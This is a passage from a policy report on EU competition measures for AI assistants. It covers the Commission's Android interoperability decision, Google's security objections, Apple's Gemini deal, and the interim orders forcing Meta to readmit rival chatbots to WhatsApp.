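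That may change as assistants do more than answer questions. An ordinary app can draft a letter well enough, but it cannot order dinner while the phone is in a pocket. Early access could therefore be useful even without a data loop, because it lets rivals compete for users before switching costs build up.

Scott Morton also expects the decision to attract investment in European AI companies, which receive 6% of the world's funding for AI start-ups, compared with 61% for American ones. Access to Android would remove one risk for a European founder, but a company in California gets the same access to European phones, so the rule gives companies more reason to sell in Europe than to move there.

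If access matters as much as Scott Morton thinks, Gemini's share of assistant use on Android should fall in the EU relative to the United States from August 2027, particularly for tasks that involve other apps. If it falls equally in both places, or in neither, phone makers' defaults or the quality of the assistants probably matter more.

### Google's security objections

Google says the decision could undermine users' privacy, safety and security by exposing sensitive data or system functions to third parties, according to TechCentral.ie's *EU forces Google to open up Android and its search engine*. On 28 September 2026, Google asked the EU's General Court to annul all or part of the decision, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. The court action does not by itself suspend the decision.

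An assistant with all 11 features can read a person's messages, listen through the microphone and press buttons in a banking app. A dishonest company could offer a free assistant to collect this information, and even an honest company's assistant could follow instructions that a criminal had hidden in a restaurant's menu. People tend to click through permission requests, so consent alone would offer little protection.

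But Gemini can also misread a menu, so Google's objection cannot justify keeping the features for Gemini alone. Google made a similar argument against Epic's injunction, saying that rival stores might spread malware. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, answered in a Ninth Circuit filing that competition would make users safer than monopoly would. Competition could push assistant makers to offer better privacy, but only if users can tell which ones do. Competition does little to stop a scam that looks like a good product, so some vetting is sensible.

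The Commission lets Google restrict access to five features: central access to app data, context-aware intelligence, built-in commands for apps, screen automation and control of system settings. Google may limit them to companies that meet objective privacy, security and integrity standards, but it may not add commercial conditions. Google and independent bodies will certify the assistants and must decide on each application within four weeks.

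### How much control Google keeps

These restricted features are the ones a rival needs most. *Keeping the Gate* (Wolters Kluwer, 2026), by the competition-law scholar Alba Ribera Martínez, argues that the Commission has given Google back some of the control it meant to take away. Google will write the detailed tests, approve the outside certifiers and choose who hears appeals. Google can also suspend an assistant if it has consistent evidence of practices that could seriously harm users, but the text does not specify how strong that evidence must be.

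Some of the standards are vague. For instance, an assistant must have "advanced reasoning capabilities" and adequate protection against the main risks of AI agents. Ribera Martínez contrasts this with the Commission's 2025 decision on iPhones, which held that a gatekeeper could not decide for itself which companies would benefit from interoperability. She suggests that the Commission sees AI agents as riskier than the connected devices in that case.

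The change is one of degree, since the April draft also allowed Google to set eligibility criteria. Scott Morton, who supported the draft, did not object to them. Certification would give Google much less power if Gemini had to pass the same tests and the certifiers published the results. If Gemini failed a test, the failure would either lead Google to improve Gemini or show that the test was unreasonable. The requirement that conditions be non-discriminatory suggests that Gemini should face the same tests, but the draft terms due in February will show whether Google applies the conditions to itself.

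Ribera Martínez also objects to changes in how the Commission will check compliance. The draft required Google to supply public versions of all its progress reports, which would have let competitors spot problems and complain. The final text requires a public version of only the last report on each feature, unless the Commission asks for the others. For several features, the draft also required Google to provide APIs, while the final text describes what other companies must be able to do. She prefers APIs because an outsider can call one and check whether it behaves as documented.

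However, an API can exist and still work badly. A rule about results would let engineers compare Gemini and a rival assistant on the same dinner order, much as they could test Copilot against a rival in office software. Someone would have to repeat the test on many phones and after every update.

### Assistants on the iPhone

Article 6(7) also applies to iOS, the iPhone's operating system, but the Commission has not set out detailed measures for AI assistants there. Apple and Google announced in January 2026 that Apple's next foundation models would be based on Gemini. Scott Morton cites reports that Apple will pay about $1 billion a year. Google already pays Apple more than $20 billion a year in search revenue, and she notes that Google could return the money by raising that payment, so an outsider cannot easily tell who is paying whom.

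She worries that Google could end up supplying AI on both main mobile systems, and she wants a separate investigation. Unlike the search contracts, the agreement would give Google revenue but few of the interactions that could feed a data loop, because Apple runs the assistant, Siri, and says it will discard users' personal data after the model has processed it. Apple also still works with ChatGPT. The full terms are not public, and they may make it harder for other model makers to replace Gemini.

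Article 6(7) still applies to Apple despite the agreement. Scott Morton argues that if Siri uses Gemini to read emails or operate apps, Apple has to offer the same iOS features to competing assistants, because it still controls the operating system. In June 2026 Apple announced that it would delay the new Siri in the EU and blamed the DMA.

Apple often defends its closed system on grounds of privacy and security. Scott Morton thinks this argument fails for AI, because users are asking for an assistant that reads their email and Apple has already allowed Google in. The second reason is weaker than she suggests, because Apple chose Google and negotiated what happens to the data, while the DMA would require it to admit companies it did not choose. Apple could still set security standards for them, as Google can on Android.

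Apple also opposed the draft measures for Android in a May 2026 submission to the Commission. One of its legal arguments is that interoperability should cover only the uses a gatekeeper makes of its own features. On that reading, if Gemini used screen automation only to order food, a rival could not insist on using it to cancel subscriptions. The Commission's 2025 decision on iPhones rejected limits of that kind. If Apple's view prevailed, rivals could copy Google's assistant but would find it hard to offer anything new.

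Apple's delay shows that a company can avoid an order to share a feature by not offering the feature. In the meantime, Europeans go without the new Siri, and Apple's rivals gain nothing. Google has less room to do this because Gemini is already on European phones. The delay will hurt Apple more if Android phones in Europe offer several good assistants from 2027 and some iPhone owners switch.

### Access to the phone, not to the AI companies

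The Android decision gives AI companies access to Android devices but does not require them to open their own products. OpenAI will be able to use Android's wake-word system, but it will not have to let other companies use ChatGPT's memory or appear in ChatGPT's recommendations. The decision also gives users no new right to transfer what one assistant has learned about them to another.

The companies best placed to use the new access already have a popular assistant and the staff to pass certification. As with Samba, this makes it more likely that somebody will use what Google has to share. It also means that OpenAI could gain more than any start-up. The order reduces the advantage that Android gives Gemini against ChatGPT, which already has a very large audience.

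Opening Android to rival assistants may make little difference to a food delivery company, because whoever runs each customer's assistant can still decide which services to suggest. Google would no longer be the only company able to make that choice on Android. If most Android users eventually chose ChatGPT, a regulator would have to deal with OpenAI's control over suppliers separately.

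## Rival chatbots on WhatsApp

In October 2025 Meta, which owns WhatsApp, banned other companies' general-purpose chatbots from the service but kept its own, Meta AI. Within months, regulators in Italy and Brussels used emergency powers to order Meta to let the rival chatbots back in. The European Commission had used such powers only once since 2004.

### Why nobody leaves a messaging service alone

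A messaging service is useful only if friends and family use it too, whereas a person can change browsers alone. Suppose 30 friends all use WhatsApp but would all prefer Signal. The first to leave loses touch with the other 29, so each waits for the rest and nobody switches. Italy's competition authority calls this a coordination problem (AGCM, 2025). People can install both apps, but they still message their friends on the one that everybody checks.

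The AGCM estimated that in November 2025 WhatsApp had 40% to 50% of monthly users of messaging apps in the EU, and Messenger, also owned by Meta, had 20% to 30%. It published ranges to protect confidential figures. These shares understate WhatsApp's reach because many people use several apps. At least 80% of Italy's population used WhatsApp every month. An Italian phone company told the AGCM that some customers activate a SIM card only because WhatsApp requires a phone number.

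### Chatbots as contacts

WhatsApp's business API lets a company connect its own systems to the service. An airline, for example, can use it to answer passengers' questions. Chatbot makers used it to offer their chatbots to WhatsApp users, who didn't need to download another app. A user added the chatbot as a contact and sent it a message, WhatsApp passed the message to the chatbot company, and the company's model wrote the reply.

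The Spanish company Elcano launched its chatbot, Luzia, on WhatsApp and Telegram in April 2023, nine months before Luzia had an app. The Interaction Company of California built its assistant, Poke, to work only inside messaging services, where it handles users' email and calendars. OpenAI, which already had a very popular website and app, added ChatGPT to WhatsApp in December 2024. According to an internal OpenAI document, WhatsApp would introduce people to ChatGPT "before graduating them" to OpenAI's own app, and would counter Meta's advantage in distribution.

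Meta had encouraged AI chatbots on WhatsApp by advertising tools for building them, and at first it charged for their conversations. Elcano said its payments grew from about $5,000 a month to more than $1 million in a little over a year. In November 2024 Meta made replies to users free for all businesses, including those that used AI to write them.

Meta added Meta AI to WhatsApp in March 2025, placing it in the search bar and later in the menu for forwarding messages. It can also take part in group chats, which other chatbots could not. By November, 500,000 to 1 million Italians a day used it in WhatsApp, while 50,000 to 500,000 used ChatGPT there.

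### Meta's reasons for the ban

Meta's new terms barred AI companies from WhatsApp's business API if AI was the main thing they offered. A restaurant, for example, could still use AI to take bookings. Meta reserved the right to decide which companies the ban covered. The terms took effect on 15 October 2025 for newcomers and on 15 January 2026 for existing chatbots.

Meta said it built the business API for companies to talk to their customers, not for general-purpose chatbots. This is hard to reconcile with its earlier advertising, though Meta says the 2024 price change concerned ordinary business messages. It also said that chatbots had "put a strain on our systems" (Reuters, *Italy watchdog orders Meta to halt WhatsApp terms barring rival AI chatbots*, 2025), and told the AGCM that they caused interruptions even at low levels of use.

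OpenAI replied that a chatbot's message uses no more of WhatsApp's resources than any other message, because OpenAI does the computing. It had a few million weekly users on WhatsApp, which has more than 2 billion. OpenAI also offered to contribute money and staff, but said Meta told it that the issue was strategic priorities. Meta's evidence of interruptions is confidential, so outsiders cannot judge it. But Meta later offered to readmit the chatbots for a fee, which suggests that its systems could carry them if it was paid.

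Meta also argued that WhatsApp mattered little to chatbot makers. The ban affected fewer than ten of about 600,000 business accounts using the API in the EU, and successful assistants such as Gemini and Claude had never been on WhatsApp. The argument is good for OpenAI, whose WhatsApp users were probably less than 1% of ChatGPT's total, but much weaker for Poke, which has no app of its own. Interaction pointed out that Meta itself had chosen WhatsApp as the main place to offer Meta AI.

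### The legal test for an emergency order

Competition authorities can issue temporary orders, called interim measures, while they investigate. Under EU law the Commission must show that the company appears at first sight to have broken competition law, and that waiting would risk serious and irreparable harm to competition. Italian law sets a similar test.

The second condition is irreparable harm to the market, not just to the companies that complain. Harm is irreparable if a later decision could not undo it, for instance because start-ups have closed or users have grown attached to one assistant. Meta told the AGCM that users can switch chatbots with little or no effort or expense. But its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had told investors in April 2025 that an assistant's memory of past conversations would increasingly set it apart from others. He also doubted that people would use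 several assistants for the same purpose.

The first condition was harder to meet because the 2007 Microsoft judgment condemned a refusal to deal only if, among other things, competitors could not do without what the company withheld, and ChatGPT can do without WhatsApp. However, the EU's Court of Justice relaxed this requirement in February 2025, in a case about Android Auto, Google's system for using phone apps on a car's screen. Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures* argues that the ruling covers WhatsApp because Meta developed the business API for other companies to use.

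The law firm Steptoe explains that authorities can condemn a company more easily for withdrawing access than for refusing it from the start. This difference protects companies that have built a business on a promise of access, but it gives a dominant company a reason never to open an interface it might later want to close. Steptoe still expects the final decision against Meta to depend on whether rival assistants need the business API or just find it useful.

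### Italy, Brazil and the Commission

Italy acted first because its competition authority, the AGCM, was already investigating Meta's installation of Meta AI in WhatsApp. The AGCM had opened that case in July 2025 and extended it to the new terms in November. On 24 December it ordered Meta to suspend the terms immediately (AGCM, *Meta AI*, 2025). According to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, Meta responded by letting chatbots use WhatsApp in Italy for a fee. Brazil's competition authority issued its own order on 12 January 2026, but a federal court soon suspended it at Meta's request.

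The Commission opened its case on 4 December 2025 after complaints, including ones from Interaction and the French start-up Agentik (The News International, *EU orders Meta to allow free WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, 2026). It left Italy to the Italian competition authority, the AGCM. In February it sent Meta formal objections, and in March Meta offered chatbots paid access. The Commission concluded that the fee was in practice equivalent to the ban. In May Meta offered a month of free access (Hancock, *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*).

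On 9 June 2026 the Commission gave Meta five working days to restore the terms that applied before 15 October 2025, including free access to WhatsApp (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). If Meta does not comply, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover and add daily penalties.

| Authority | Interim order | What followed |
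|---|---|---|
| Italy | December 2025: suspend the new terms | Meta charged a fee; the AGCM closed its case in June 2026 |
| Brazil | January 2026 | A federal court suspended the order |
| European Commission | June 2026: restore free access | Meta appealed in August; the main investigation continues |

The AGCM closed its case because the Commission had extended its own investigation to Italy, according to *Italy regulator drops investigation into Meta's WhatsApp AI bot* (Armellini, 2026). Meta is challenging the Commission's order in the EU's General Court. The Commission published the full decision in October. In it, the Commission rejected Meta's claims that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified the ban and that the fee gave rivals meaningful access, according to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. Steptoe, writing after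 the June deadline, noted that nobody had publicly confirmed whether Meta had complied with the order.

The order applies until the Commission reaches a final decision, or June 2029 at the latest. It restores only the access rivals had before, which did not include a place in the search bar or in group chats. OpenAI told the AGCM that people often adopt an assistant because their friends use it, and that Meta AI's exclusive access to group chats strengthens this effect. If a group of friends plans a holiday with Meta AI in their chat, each of them has a reason to use the same assistant. An assistant could then gain a direct network effect of its own, which ordinary chatbots lack.

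### The price of access

Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, said the fee was too high for competitors to sustain but gave no figure (*Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, 2026).

Even a small charge per message can be prohibitive for a chatbot provider. Suppose a company pays 5 cents for each reply it sends on WhatsApp. A restaurant that sends four replies to confirm a table for an €80 meal pays 20 cents. A chatbot provider that sends a regular user 200 replies a month pays €10 for that user, and most users don't pay for their chatbot. Meta doesn't have to pay another company to send Meta AI's replies on WhatsApp.

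Meta complained that the Commission was letting "OpenAI and some of the largest companies in the world" use a paid product for free (Chan 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). The complaint has some merit, since carrying messages costs money and OpenAI can afford to pay. But under the old terms other businesses' replies were free too. A charge based on Meta's costs might be fairer than either side's position, but the Commission would have to work out those costs, much as American regulators had to set charges for connecting long-distance calls after AT&T's break-up. Restoring the old terms avoided that work because Meta had chosen the price itself.

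### How many users the chatbots lost

The available figures come from the chatbot makers and predate the ban. In 2024 Elcano tried to move Luzia's WhatsApp users to its own app, and total monthly users fell by 50% to 60%. Elcano expected 25% to 50% of its WhatsApp users to move elsewhere after the ban at best, and no more than 20% at worst.

OpenAI said that most of its WhatsApp users had never used ChatGPT before, and that nearly all of them used it only there. When it sent them notifications encouraging them to install the app, very few did. It predicted that it would immediately lose millions of weekly users worldwide.

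Both companies wanted the AGCM to act, so they had a reason to stress the danger. Meta replied that most use of Luzia already took place in Luzia's own app, and that chatbots could send their WhatsApp users a message directing them elsewhere. But Elcano's failed move in 2024 is fairly strong evidence of the danger, because it happened before the dispute began. Comparing how many people used Luzia and Poke in any form before and after January 2026 would show how many users the two chatbots lost because of the ban.

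### Connecting WhatsApp to other messaging services

The DMA targets WhatsApp's network effect more directly. Article 7 requires a gatekeeper's messaging service to exchange messages, free of charge and with the same level of security, with competing services that request it. The duty first covers text, pictures and files sent between two people, then extends to group chats two years after the Commission designates the service and to calls after four years. The Commission designated WhatsApp and Messenger in September 2023. If the rule worked fully, the 30 friends could move to another app one at a time and stay in touch.

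Steptoe notes that Article 7 opens a messaging service to rival messaging services but does not cover AI assistants on a business API. The Commission therefore used general competition law against the chatbot ban.

Meta opened WhatsApp to outside services in Europe in November 2025, starting with two small newcomers, BirdyChat and Haiket. Signal and Threema, the established privacy-focused apps that could have brought the most users, stayed out. They had said in 2024 that they would not connect because they did not want to weaken their protections.

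WhatsApp users also have to switch the feature on before they can chat with people on other services. If three of the 29 friends who stay on WhatsApp switch it on, someone who moves to BirdyChat can reach only those three. The remedy therefore depends on people who have little reason to act, as the European version of Windows without Media Player depended on PC makers. Because WhatsApp had two small partners and required this extra step, probably few conversations crossed between services in the first months.

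### Why these orders came faster

| Case | Conduct began | First order in force | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and browsers, United States | 1995 | November 2002 | About 7 years |
| Microsoft and server protocols, EU | October 1998 | March 2004 | More than 5 years |
| WhatsApp, Italy | October 2025 | December 2025 | 10 weeks |
| WhatsApp, European Commission | October 2025 | June 2026 | 8 months |

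The WhatsApp orders came faster partly because interim measures require only provisional proof. They were also simple because Meta had run the business API for years, rivals had already written software for it, and the authorities could restore terms Meta had already published. Ribera said the order required no new engineering. Interim orders work much better for preserving access than for creating it. Microsoft's protocols had no usable documentation in 1998, so if an interim order had required disclosure, rivals would still have had to wait for Microsoft to write the documentation. The same would probably be true of the Android features that Google has never shared.

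Acting quickly did not guarantee results either. Italy issued its order before the ban took effect for existing chatbots, but Meta responded by introducing a fee. If that fee was as high as the one the Commission rejected, the order did little to help the chatbots. Elsewhere in Europe, they faced the ban or the fee for about five months before the Commission acted.

An early order can also be wrong. If Meta wins, it will have carried its rivals' messages for free for up to three years, though with so few accounts the cost should be modest. A start-up that closes during a long investigation cannot reopen even if it later wins, which is a reason to act early when an order only restores old terms. The courts may still disagree. In 2001 the Commission imposed interim measures on IMS Health, a supplier of pharmaceutical sales data. According to Steptoe, the court suspended that order within months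 because it had serious doubts about the legal reasoning and thought the harm could be repaired. The Commission later withdrew the order.
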